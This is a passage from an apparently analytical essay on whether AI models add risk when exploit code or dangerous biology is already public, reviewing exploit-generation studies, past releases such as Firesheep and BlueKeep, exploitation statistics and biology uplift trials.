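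Models have also built exploits outside these fixed test sets. Sajadi and colleagues gave AXE an ordinary code scanner's warnings, which are often imprecise. AXE used one of them to build a working exploit for a flaw that the software's developers had patched without publishing an advisory. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan gave two agents a flaw with no public exploit in QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine. They solved most of the challenges in less than an hour each. Neither case involved an attack on a real victim, but the agents could not have copied their exploits from elsewhere.

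### Where good exploit code already exists

The numbers can also be read in the user's favor, as showing that the model has little left to do if a reliable exploit is already public. CVE-GENIE's agents, for example, are instructed to reuse any exploit they find in an advisory and check that it works.

Ullah and colleagues report how the system handled one flaw, in a Python library that reads database queries, when it was given different amounts of published information. With the full advisory, the system found an exploit in the text and confirmed that it worked. Without the advisory, it inferred a similar exploit from a test that the library's developers had published with their patch, which took nine minutes and cost $0.67. With only the description, it failed once and then succeeded, at a total cost of $4.50. The system therefore added little beyond the set-up for a user who had the advisory,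 but it gave a user who had only the description an exploit they did not already have.

It is less clear how much public code helped CVE-GENIE overall. The results for the 25 most common types of flaw add up to a success rate of about 56% with a public proof of concept and 43% without one. But Ullah and colleagues also report that 54% of the successes had no public proof of concept, although only about 49% of all the flaws lacked one in their advisory. That would mean the system did slightly better without public code. The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile, but in both the system often succeeded with no exploit to copy.

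A model can also improve on exploits that already exist. One of the Chrome flaws in ExploitBench had public exploits that worked only some of the time. Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time, using an approach that one of the benchmark's developers had discussed with a public exploit's author and dismissed as too complex. Cheng and colleagues point out that reliability is often critical because an attacker may get only one attempt. In such a case, the model's help would be valuable to an attacker even though working exploit code was already public.

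The counter-reading is therefore strongest for old flaws that already have polished, reliable attack tools, where a model can save its user little more than some set-up. It is weak for the user in the opening example, who has an advisory and a patch but no code.

### The missing comparison with people

Fang, Ullah, Shaikh and Xiao, each with colleagues, tested models, but none of them gave the same flaws to people working without a model. Their results show roughly how often a model succeeds, but not the chance that a person succeeds with the model ($p_1$) or without it ($p_0$).

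How much a model adds depends on the skill of the person using it. Suppose a model can build an exploit for a given flaw, and three people use it on the same advisory. A professional exploit writer who would have finished in two days saves two days. An administrator who knows the software but has never written an exploit might get one they couldn't have written themselves. A complete novice might gain nothing, because they don't know how to set up the test machine or recognize a failed attempt.

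Xiao and colleagues write that a lone operator can now turn a month of patches into exploits in an afternoon, for a few thousand dollars and "with no specialized expertise". Their experiment supports the claim about speed better than the others. The Windows test cost $15,700 and produced exploits for 8 of 21 patches. Anthropic's own researchers ran the test and gave the model a prepared test machine, reconstructed program code and a comparison of the versions before and after each patch. The experiment did not test whether a novice could have arranged all this, perhaps with the model's help.

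Other evidence about people is indirect. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant in which 16 of 25 N-days took a month or more to exploit. Attackers may have needed that time to write the code, but they may also have been busy with other targets. Microsoft had rated exploitation "less likely" or "unlikely" for 14 of the 21 Windows flaws. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those and fully exploited one rated "unlikely". Xiao and colleagues think the ratings reflect what human researchers can do, but the ratings are forecasts, and nobody in the experiment checked them against human performance.

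To test this directly, researchers could give novices, administrators and professional exploit writers the same advisories and the same amount of time, and let a random half of each group use a model. The administrators would matter most for the user's argument, because they can read an advisory but may be unable to build a working exploit from it. Step 3 would hold for people like them if they built about as many working exploits without the model as with it, but would fail if they built almost none without it and several with it, even though the advisories were public.

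## What happened when published attacks became ready-made tools

Nobody has run that comparison for AI models, but people were turning published attacks into easy-to-use tools long before AI assistants existed. What happened after those tools were released is indirect evidence of what an assistant adds when it builds one.

### Firesheep and BadUSB

In 2010 many popular websites encrypted the page where users typed their passwords but not the pages that followed, so anyone on the same open wireless network could take over an account once its owner had logged in. The programmer Eric Butler (2010), in *Firesheep*, called this "a widely known problem that has been talked about to death". Butler and Gallagher (2010), in *Firesheep, a day later*, acknowledged that Firesheep was not the first tool to exploit it.

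On October 24 Butler released Firesheep, a free add-on for the Firefox browser that reduced the attack to a double-click. He wanted to force websites to encrypt everything. Within a week, another developer had built a follow-up that automatically hijacked Twitter accounts and posted a message from them, Butler wrote in *Firesheep, a week later*. In a talk that December, Butler and Gallagher reported 919,997 downloads of Firesheep.

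In Network Computing's *Releasing Firesheep*, a longtime supporter of full disclosure objected to "a tool my grandmother could use". The writer had taken three minutes to install Firesheep and get into a spouse's Facebook account. Everyone agreed that the weakness was already well known, but the writer objected to making it so easy to exploit.

In mid-November The Harvard Crimson (2010) reported no major changes at the sites Firesheep targeted, and Twitter said its switch to full encryption was months away. Facebook offered full encryption as an option in January 2011, and Twitter followed in March. Firesheep probably made both companies act sooner, given how long they had ignored the problem. But nobody counted the hijacked accounts, so the harm from the release is much harder to see than the benefit.

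In August 2014 Karsten Nohl and a colleague demonstrated BadUSB, an attack that reprograms the built-in software of a USB stick so that it attacks the computer. They kept their code private to give manufacturers time to respond, according to the BBC's *Attack code for 'unpatchable' USB flaw released*. In September two other researchers, Adam Caudill and Brandon Wilson, reproduced the work and published their own code on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code.

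Caudill's two arguments for releasing the BadUSB code are hard to reconcile. Help Net Security's *Researchers release BadUSB attack code* quotes him as saying that manufacturers would act only on proof "that anyone can do it". But in *On The Ethics of BadUSB*, Caudill (2014) argued that the release had not raised the risk to the average user, because the few people able to build a serious attack could have done so already. The easier the code made the attack, the more pressure it put on manufacturers, but the less plausible it is that the risk stayed the same.

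The two are easier to reconcile because Caudill and Wilson released so little. They published small demonstrations for a single chip and withheld any code that would spread from machine to machine. By the older CVSS scale, this was closer to a proof of concept than to a finished tool. Caudill expected any improvement by manufacturers to take years to have an effect. His claim about risk is hard to check because the network sensors that companies use to count attacks do not detect somebody plugging in a USB stick.

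### BlueKeep

BlueKeep is a flaw in older versions of Windows that Microsoft patched in May 2019. Microsoft feared a self-spreading attack like WannaCry, which spread worldwide in 2017, and bit-tech (2019) quotes its warning that criminals would very probably write an exploit. That summer, researchers discussed the flaw in public, and slides from a conference talk in Beijing explained much of what an exploit writer needed to know. Most exploits that existed at the time were private or deliberately disabled, according to Trend Micro's *Metasploit Publishes Working BlueKeep Exploit* (2019).

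On September 6, 2019, the security company Rapid7 released a working exploit for the BlueKeep vulnerability in Metasploit, its free, widely used collection of attack tools for testers. Rapid7's *Initial Metasploit Exploit Module for BlueKeep (CVE-2019-0708)* (2019) defended the release, arguing that defenders, especially those who depend on free tools, need access to attackers' capabilities. Almost four months after the patch, just over a million vulnerable machines were still reachable online, but Rapid7 had seen far fewer attacks than it expected.

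The worm that people had feared never appeared, but in November Microsoft reported that attackers had used the Metasploit module to install cryptocurrency-mining software on other people's computers. Crashes of the affected Windows service had risen from about 10 a day to about 100, starting the day the module was released. The module was unstable, and some of those crashes may have come from defenders testing their own machines. Microsoft thought the same group had already been running mining attacks by other means before it started using the module.

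Of the four cases, this is the best evidence that packaging matters. There had been few visible attacks even after a patch, a famous name and a summer of technical discussion had drawn attention to the flaw. Criminals then used the packaged code itself. The damage was modest, partly because users of the first version had to enter details of the target machine by hand, and a mistake crashed it.

### GitHub and the Exchange exploit

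Attackers were exploiting Microsoft Exchange, an email server, before a researcher published code for attacking it. On March 2, 2021, Microsoft announced that a Chinese group was exploiting four flaws in Exchange, and released patches. Eight days later the researcher, Nguyen Jang, posted code on GitHub that combined two of the flaws. By then at least ten state-linked groups were exploiting the flaws, according to Dark Reading, and intruders had broken into at least 30,000 servers in the United States. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, took the code down within hours.

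Jang told the journalist Lorenzo Franceschi-Bicchierai that he wanted to give people a last chance to patch "before everything go burning". He did not mind GitHub removing his code, which he said needed some tweaks before it would work. Other researchers objected strongly. In CyberScoop's *GitHub removes researcher's Exchange Server exploit, sparking industry debate*, Katie Moussouris argued that exploit code can be the incentive organizations need to patch, while others replied that small organizations cannot patch quickly even when they are frightened. Matt Graeber of the security firm Red Canary suggested that researchers study an exploit privately and publish only the defensive advice. Packet Storm's *Critics Fume After Github Removes Exploit Code For Exchange Vulnerabilities* records that Marcus Hutchins, another researcher, pointed to more than 50,000 unpatched servers and called the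 release reckless.

The code remained available after GitHub removed it, because copies stayed up on its competitor GitLab, according to Vumetric's *Microsoft's GitHub under fire after disappearing proof-of-concept exploit for critical Microsoft Exchange* (2021). Tenable's *GitHub's Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community* argues that the removal kept defenders from analyzing the exploit while attackers carried on. Both criticisms have some force, but each weakens the other because defenders could get the copies too.

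GitHub asked for comments on a new policy in April and adopted it in June. GitHub's *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021) explicitly permits dual-use security research, including exploits, and lets people appeal when GitHub restricts their code. The Hacker News (2021) traces the change to criticism of the March removal. GitHub's current policy, *Active Malware or Exploits*, restricts dual-use code only in rare cases of very widespread abuse, when attackers are using GitHub itself to deliver it, so Jang's code would probably stay up today.

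GitHub's reason is that publishing exploits is "a net benefit to the security community". This judgment concerns code that everyone can see, so it provides little evidence about whether giving code to one person in private is also beneficial.

### Attack rates with and without public code

Four stories cannot show how often packaging an exploit as a tool leads to attacks. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020), a CERT/CC study, found public exploits for only 3,164 of 75,807 published flaws over six years, or about 4%. When exploit code did appear, the median delay was two days.

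*Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* (2021), by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute, is the most detailed comparison and covers almost 60,000 flaws published from 2017 to 2020. Kenna sells software for deciding which flaws to fix first, and Cyentia did the analysis. Public exploit code existed for 6.5% of the flaws, sensors detected attacks on 3.7%, and 1.3% had both.

By these figures, attacks were detected on about 20% of the flaws with public code and about 2.6% of those without, a ratio of nearly eight. However, about two-thirds of the exploited flaws had no public code. Exploited flaws with public code had nearly 15 times as much attack activity as exploited flaws without it, across six times as many organizations.

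Ease of use also seems to matter. In Kenna Security's *Is GitHub a Source for Exploits?*, the data scientist Jay Jacobs describes the chance of exploitation rising from 3.7% to 37.1% when the exploit is in Metasploit, where anybody can run it.

Mandiant appears to disagree about timing. It studied flaws disclosed in 2023 and found no consistent correlation between the release of an exploit and the timing of attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. Mandiant thinks the difficulty of the exploit and the value of the target matter more. Attackers quickly used public code for a simple flaw in a WordPress shopping plugin, but took much longer to exploit a difficult one in Fortinet's network software, although exploits for that were public too. Mandiant still found known exploitation of 28% of the flaws with public code, which is higher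 than Kenna's 20%.

*Expected Exploitability* (2021) cites Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci for the conclusion that a published proof of concept is not a good indicator of attacks. *Predicting Exploitation of Disclosed Software Vulnerabilities Using Open-source Data* (2017) cites the same researchers for the finding that a proof of concept is a much better indicator of attacks than a severity score. Both can be right, since most public code goes unused and severity scores are a very poor guide.

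### Why the correlation overstates the effect

Researchers and criminals both write exploits for flaws that are worth exploiting. A flaw in popular software that is easy to attack from the internet will attract both, even if the criminals never look at the researchers' code.

This alone could produce a gap about as large as the one Kenna and Cyentia found. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 flaws are attractive to attackers, who exploit 30% of them and 1% of the other 900. Researchers publish code for 50 of the attractive flaws and 50 of the rest, and the code has no effect on what attackers do. Attackers would still exploit 15.5% of the flaws with public code and 2.6% of those without, a ratio of about six.

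The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) avoids this problem because it estimates only the probability that attackers will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days, not the cause. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) lists public exploit code among EPSS's inputs. The code would be a useful input even if it were only a sign that a flaw is attractive to attackers, so its use in EPSS is not evidence that publishing code causes attacks.

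Attacks can also be the cause of published exploit code rather than its result. Jang wrote his Exchange exploit because attackers were already using the flaws, but in a data set like Kenna's, the Exchange flaws would still count as heavily attacked flaws with public code.

Timing is better evidence, because it can show what changed after the code came out. An earlier volume, Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 1*, reports that detections of exploitation jump fivefold once somebody releases code. In Volume 7, attacks came 98 days earlier on average when the code came out before the patch rather than after it. All the flaws in the Volume 7 comparison had public code, so the result does not depend on which flaws attract code. But code may come out before a patch because attackers have already found the flaw, in which case the attacks would have been early anyway.

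The Cyentia Institute also raised a measurement problem itself. Companies detect attacks with signatures, which are patterns that identify a known attack, and public code makes signatures easier to write. Releasing code might therefore reveal attacks that were already happening. Kenna and Cyentia tested this and found that signatures arrived later when the code preceded the patch. That is a fair reply on the 98 days, but it does not address the 15-fold difference between flaws with public code and flaws without it, because sensors may be worse at recognizing unpublished attacks.

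Kenna and Cyentia say they ruled out every other hypothesis that might explain the earlier attacks, but they tested only two. A true effect of zero is unlikely, given BlueKeep and the fivefold jump, but these ratios can't be used to estimate the effect's size.

### How fast attacks now come

The time from disclosure to attack has shrunk, but the figures depend heavily on what people measure. The first row below comes from Mandiant and the others from the security company VulnCheck.

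| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time from patch to first exploitation | 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 | −7 days in 2025 (estimate) |
| Median time from CVE publication to known exploitation | 120 days in 2025 | 80 days in the first half of 2026 |
| Share of newly exploited flaws attacked on or before CVE publication | 28.9% in 2025 | 23.4% in the first half of 2026 |

Attacks began, on average, before there was a patch, according to figures in Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026). In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) of VulnCheck counted 495 newly exploited flaws. About 200 flaws came under attack within a month of publication, about as many as in 2024 and 2025, even though the number of published flaws had grown sharply.

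These figures are weaker evidence about published attacks than they seem. Attackers who exploit a flaw before anyone discloses it are not using a published attack, so no assistant's policy on public material would have stopped them. The figures also cover only the first attack on each flaw, while publication mostly helps later attackers. In 2025, for example, at least two groups exploited a SharePoint flaw before Microsoft released patches, and three more exploited it afterwards.

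We also can't learn much about AI from this history yet. Kutscher (2026) writes in *M-Trends 2026* that Mandiant does not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, and Claude Fable 5 reached the public only in June 2026. But AI has already changed what "public exploit" means. VulnCheck (2026) tracked more than 14,400 exploits for flaws from 2025 and attributed much of the growth to AI-generated code, some of which does not work. When a user says that exploits for a flaw are already online, those exploits may not work, in which case an assistant that produces a working one adds more than the number of published exploits suggests.

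### What defenders gained

People who release exploits say that doing so creates pressure to fix the flaw, improves detection and gives defenders a way to test. Firesheep is decent evidence that a release can put pressure on companies, but the evidence that public code makes system owners patch faster is poor. Kenna and Cyentia found that organizations took 63 days on average to fix flaws whose exploits came out before the patch, and 53 days when the patch came first. They conclude that early release does not speed up fixing. But they counted from the CVE's publication, so some of the extra ten days may be time administrators spent waiting for a patch.

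Neither number measures what would have happened with no public code, which is the comparison Jang and Moussouris had in mind. Defenders did best when the patch was already out, as it is in the opening example. In the previous volume of the series, they stayed ahead of attackers most of the time if the patch came before the exploit.

The benefit for detection and testing is clear even without statistics. Rapid7 told defenders how attacks with its BlueKeep module would look on a network and urged them to test their intrusion-prevention systems against it. It also warned that such a system could crash an unpatched machine by interrupting the attack, which defenders would much rather learn from a test than from a real attack.

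### A private answer compared with a public release

The record moderately supports the claim that packaging a public attack adds risk. It counts against step 3 of the user's argument, because people used packaged tools to attack even when descriptions were already available. It doesn't show that every release does harm, and most released code seems to go unused.

A single answer from an assistant reaches far fewer people than any of these releases. Kenna and Cyentia think public code spreads attacks because other people build it into hacking tools and malware. Code given privately to one user spreads that way only if the user passes it on, so the 15-fold figure can't be used to estimate the effect of one answer. But a policy of answering is more like a release to everyone who thinks to ask, and the assistant can also help them use the code. The first BlueKeep module didn't work for users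 who did not know what to enter, and an assistant could have answered their questions.

Most of the defensive benefits disappear when an assistant answers privately, because neither the software company nor the people who write signatures see the answer. If the assistant writes a somewhat different program for each user, capturing one may not help defenders much in recognizing the next.

An administrator with two hundred servers can test them as well with a private exploit as with a public one, without giving it to every criminal who reads GitHub. A private answer from an AI assistant can therefore be better than a public release if a defender is asking, but it is worse if an attacker is, because the victims have had no chance to study the code.

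## Biology: disputes over publication and tests of whether instructions are enough

Criminals could use Rapid7's BlueKeep module because a finished exploit runs on anybody's computer. A biological method, by contrast, requires someone to obtain materials, do the work by hand and notice when it has gone wrong, and even a complete and accurate paper may not teach them how.

Step 2 of the user's argument, that whoever wants the attack can get it without the assistant, may be false in biology, because reading the literature does not make a novice able to use it. But step 3, that the assistant's help adds no harm, may still be true, because the assistant's instructions might not be enough either. Step 3 therefore needs a direct test, and several groups have tried to provide one.

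### What written instructions leave out

In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. None of them managed it from written sources alone. Those that succeeded had been in touch with people who already had a working laser. These people had tacit knowledge that the papers lacked, and they did not always know which of their own habits mattered.

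Biologists rely on several kinds of tacit knowledge. Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, distinguish judgment that experts could put into words but seldom do, muscle memory, and know-how that is spread across a team. An assistant can probably help most with unspoken judgment, since somebody may have written it down in an obscure place, but it cannot practice for the user.

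Jia and colleagues, who work at the biosecurity organization SecureBio, think their field relies too much on inexperience as a barrier. They estimate that a person without supervision can learn basic hands-on techniques in weeks, but needs years to learn to diagnose failures that no manual covers. They note that 7,500 students a year compete in iGEM, a contest in engineering biological systems. These students are evidence that people can learn the skills, but weaker evidence that someone could learn them alone, because they usually have supervisors and equipped laboratories.

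### Mousepox, bird flu and horsepox

Biologists were arguing about whether publication adds risk long before AI assistants existed. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to control mouse plagues by making mice infertile reported that they had accidentally created a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox does not infect people, but it is related to smallpox, and critics feared that someone would try something similar with smallpox. Defenders of publication replied that earlier papers on related viruses had already pointed toward the result. Even if they were right, the paper and the news coverage still created an attention hazard, because they singled out one result in a large literature that might interest a weapons maker.

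In 2011 two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers on laboratory-made H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which stand in for people in flu research. That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended publishing the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work.

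Kawaoka replied in *Nature* the following month with an argument very close to the user's. He wrote that enough information was already public for somebody to make such a virus, and that redaction would hinder legitimate scientists without stopping anyone who meant harm. The board's plan also depended on getting the redacted details to the researchers and health officials who needed them, and nobody found a workable way to do this. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised manuscripts and changed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

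When it reversed its position, the board judged that the revised papers would not immediately enable misuse and that the findings could help countries watch for dangerous strains. It did not conclude that the details were already public, though people sometimes cite the reversal as support for the availability argument.

In January 2018 David Evans of the University of Alberta and colleagues published an account of how they had made horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox is another relative of smallpox, which killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century and which only two laboratories may officially keep. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, argued that the paper lowered the technical hurdles to making smallpox, partly by explaining how the team had dealt with difficulties. Some virologists thought it was no great technical advance. Inglesby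 answered that compiling the full details in one manuscript was still unwise. He added that the vaccine research the team gave as a purpose did not require publication, and that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had since said it would have shared its own horsepox strain.

Esvelt (2018) conceded in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* that scientists' ability to build large poxviruses was "hardly a secret" to anyone who knew synthetic biology. But he argued that most people would never have connected this to dangerous viruses, and that news articles about horsepox made the connection for them.

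Esvelt also objected to citing or linking to hazards that are already public. Each citation seems nearly harmless, he wrote, but together they make dangerous details easy for everyone to find, so he left the references out of his own paragraph on the subject. His objection challenges the middle position, which allows an assistant to repeat what is public. But a private answer adds no permanent link for others to follow, so his point applies more to a policy of directing everyone who asks to the right paper than to a single reply.

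Diane DiEuliis, Kavita Berger and Gigi Gronvall were more reassuring in the journal *Health Security* in 2017, judging that making such viruses was technically challenging and would remain so after the horsepox paper came out. This is compatible with what Inglesby wrote, because a paper can save a skilled group months of trial and error and still be useless to a beginner. Much of the dispute was therefore about which attackers to worry about, and an assistant complicates the answer if it can bring a beginner closer to a skilled group's level of ability.

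### Publishing a paper without all its data

In October 2025 *Science* published a paper with limits on access to its details, close to what the advisory board had wanted for bird flu. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen for dangerous orders. A team led by Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft showed, working entirely on computers, that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that the software often missed them. The team worked with the companies on a fix before publishing. The paper describes the problem and the fix, but a nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, holds the sensitive data and code and decides which applicants may see which parts.

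The paper on this work is public, but the files are restricted. An assistant could therefore summarize the paper without revealing anything new, but reconstructing the files would undo the restriction. OpenAI's ban on filling gaps in restricted material rightly rules that out. A specialist with similar tools could probably still redo much of the work without the files, but a person without that training cannot.

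### Trials of written plans

If help with published biology adds nothing, people with a model should do no better than people with only the internet. The first trials were roughly consistent with this. In January 2024 the research institute RAND reported a trial in which 12 teams of three planned a biological attack, some with only the internet and some also with a 2023 model. The viability of their plans did not differ significantly. In the same month OpenAI published a trial with 50 biologists who had PhDs and 50 students. Biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points out of 10 higher for accuracy than those without it, and students scored 0.25 higher, but both differences could have been due to chance.

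These results are now mostly of historical interest. The models were far weaker than current ones, and they refused some requests from RAND's participants, so the RAND trial partly measured the safeguards.

Anthropic got a different result in May 2025, when it tested Claude Opus 4. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet earned 25% of the available marks on average, and those who also had Opus 4 earned 63%. Anthropic released the model under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that they were needed. In a 2026 trial for Claude Mythos Preview, 33 biologists with PhDs took part, and the scores were 37% with the internet and 64% with a model.

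However, a plan can earn most of the marks and still contain one error that would ruin it, so marks do not measure the chance of success. In both 2025 and 2026, Anthropic reported that even the best plans were not fully workable. If all the plans from both the internet group and the model group would have failed, the added harm would be zero, however large the difference in marks.

The largest measured effect comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), in which novices worked on eight sets of computer-based problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets where a comparison was possible, they also outscored experts who had only the internet. The models often did better alone than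 with a novice, so the novices were not making full use of them.

Results from late 2026 are harder to use because the published comparisons are weaker. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which teams had 16 hours to complete a demanding scenario. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 16 participants in each scenario, 13 in one and 14 in the other said the task would have been impossible in the time without the model. These are people's guesses about what they would have done without it. No report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

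Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices planned the reconstruction of a dangerous virus with either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material uplift. Comparing two models cannot establish this by itself, because both could help more than the internet by the same amount. Reflection also acknowledges that the sample was small and included a significant outlier.

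### Novices in the laboratory

In a 2025 pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, ten employees without laboratory experience attempted a harmless task, five of them using OpenAI's o1 model. Those five seemed to do slightly better, but ten people are too few to establish whether the model helped.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger trial. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The participants worked alone, with harmless materials, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus. They did this in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Staff gave them goals but no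 instructions, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. The results were far below what anyone had predicted.

| Completed all three central tasks | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
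| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Observed | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

On its face, this result supports the user. The models had no measurable effect on whether novices finished, and both groups rated YouTube, which anyone can watch, as more helpful than any single model. The result also counts against the idea that beginners can learn what they need in a few weeks, since over 90% of the novices did not complete the work in eight weeks.

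But nine successes are too few to show that the models made no difference. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two groups' completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with the models cutting the rate by about three-quarters or raising it to more than two and a half times the rate without them. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

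Results on the smaller steps suggest that the models helped somewhat. In the model group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 stages, and at 21 of them a larger share of the model group than of the internet group reached the stage. In an analysis they decided on only after seeing the data, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that models make success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

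The trial could overstate or understate what a real attacker could do with AI. Participants got a working laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to find, and they never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. But they had only four hours of training in using AI and could not study at home. Most of the AI models they used were already available in June 2025, almost a year and a half ago.

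An analysis of the participants' records suggests that the age of the models matters. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint SecureBio and RAND study by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, examined a task in which people first had to choose the right materials from a list, which takes analysis but no manual skill. The original trial recorded 56 of the 60 model users who requested materials as having chosen correctly, but many had requested several items and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people went into their last attempt with both the right materials and the right method. The 12 who finished the task were 41% of those 29. They were only 21% of the 56, which had made a lack of manual skill seem to be the problem.

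Bad advice therefore caused some of the failures that people had blamed on a lack of tacit knowledge. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered and handle badly written questions much better than the 2025 models did. The 41% is probably too high for novices in general, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the lab. Nobody has published a repeat of the full trial with current models.

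### Why plans and experiments give different answers

Zhang's fourfold effect and the null result in the laboratory are less contradictory than they look, because a large effect on plans can be very hard to detect in a trial where hardly anyone finishes. To use invented numbers, if a model raises a novice's chance of making a sound plan from 20% to 80%, but only 10% of people with a sound plan can carry it out, the chance of finishing rises from 2% to 8%. That is still a fourfold increase, but in groups the size of Hong's it would mean about two successes in one group and six in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

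This cannot be the whole explanation. The pooled laboratory estimate makes an effect above 2.62 on a typical task unlikely, and Zhang's interval starts at 2.63. The two studies measured different things, so it means little that these ranges narrowly fail to overlap, but the laboratory effect does seem smaller. Feedback may be one reason. Laboratory participants could try each task as often as they liked, so somebody with a poor plan could find out and improve it, whereas a written answer is graded once. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, also concludes that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

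The difference also depends on what kind of help people need. Written tests mostly reward explaining and planning. Models were good at both in the laboratory trial too, and participants easily got step-by-step instructions for growing cells. But much of that material was available elsewhere, which may be why the internet group also did better at this task than the researchers had expected.

Help with troubleshooting could add more, because a novice has no experienced colleague to ask. Models have done very well on written tests of troubleshooting for some time. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties in early 2025. But experts wrote those questions and had already picked out the relevant facts. A novice at a bench has to notice that something is wrong and know what to report. In software, by contrast,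 an agent can run the failing code and read the error message itself. Some novices sent the models photographs of their work, but the number they sent did not predict success at growing cells.

Newer tests that resemble daily laboratory work still find weaknesses in AI agents. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents the records from 20 real decision points in drug discovery and genomics and asked what the laboratory should do next. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, met 40.8% of the criteria. Agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the knowledge. Experts can give such hints but novices usually cannot, so the same assistant may help a trained person more than a beginner. No large laboratory trial has tested people with some training, who are probably a more serious threat than complete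 beginners.

### Small effects and severe harm

Anthropic has concluded that its recent models do give such people some additional help. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a new one. Other people have already made known weapons and often described them, so this judgment amounts to denying step 3. It does not contradict Hong and colleagues, whose participants had less experience and used older models. Anthropic is somewhat uncertain about the judgment and kept its biological safeguards in place, as it did three weeks later for Claude Opus 5.5.

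The laboratory trial's result is uncertain. For most products, that would be a reason to wait for a bigger trial, but an assistant has to answer or refuse in the meantime. How much the uncertainty matters depends on what could go wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a policy of answering has a 90% chance of changing nothing and a 10% chance of adding one in 10,000 to the yearly probability of an outbreak that kills a million people. The most likely effect is then zero, but the expected effect is ten deaths a year, which no trial with 153 people could detect.

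In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. They evidently think novices' laboratory skill is only one of several obstacles. But if the harm is a pandemic, even a much smaller increase would matter.

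This reasoning needs a limit, because anyone can assign a small probability of disaster to almost any question about biology. Refusals can also lead to deaths if they slow work on vaccines or treatments. The test for compiled facts applies here too. Someone should be able to name the obstacle the answer would remove and give some evidence that it is holding people back. Helping an unknown person fix a failing experiment with a dangerous virus meets that test, even though nobody has measured the uplift precisely. Explaining why the horsepox paper alarmed people does not meet it, because newspapers explained that in 2018.

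## Compared with what: choosing the baseline

Most of the biology trials compared people who had a model with people who had only the internet, whereas Reflection compared two models with each other. The claim that an attack is "already public" also depends on a comparison, but the people who make it seldom say whether they are comparing the assistant with a library, a search engine, last year's models or a rival's chatbot. People have argued about this choice longest over open-weight models, because a developer cannot withdraw one after release.

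### Six steps for one request

Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for assessing how much open models add to a given kind of misuse. They based the steps on threat modeling, which security engineers use to work out who might attack a system and how. The same steps can also apply to a single request, such as the one for exploit code in the opening example.

1. Identify the threat, including who might carry it out and with what resources. Here it is mainly criminals who can read the advisory but could not write the exploit, since state hackers can write their own.
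2. Estimate the existing risk without the model. This means finding out how many attackers already have working code for the flaw and how often they use it.
3. Describe the existing defenses. A patch is out, so much depends on how many servers still lack it, and on whether another layer of protection would stop the attack anyway.
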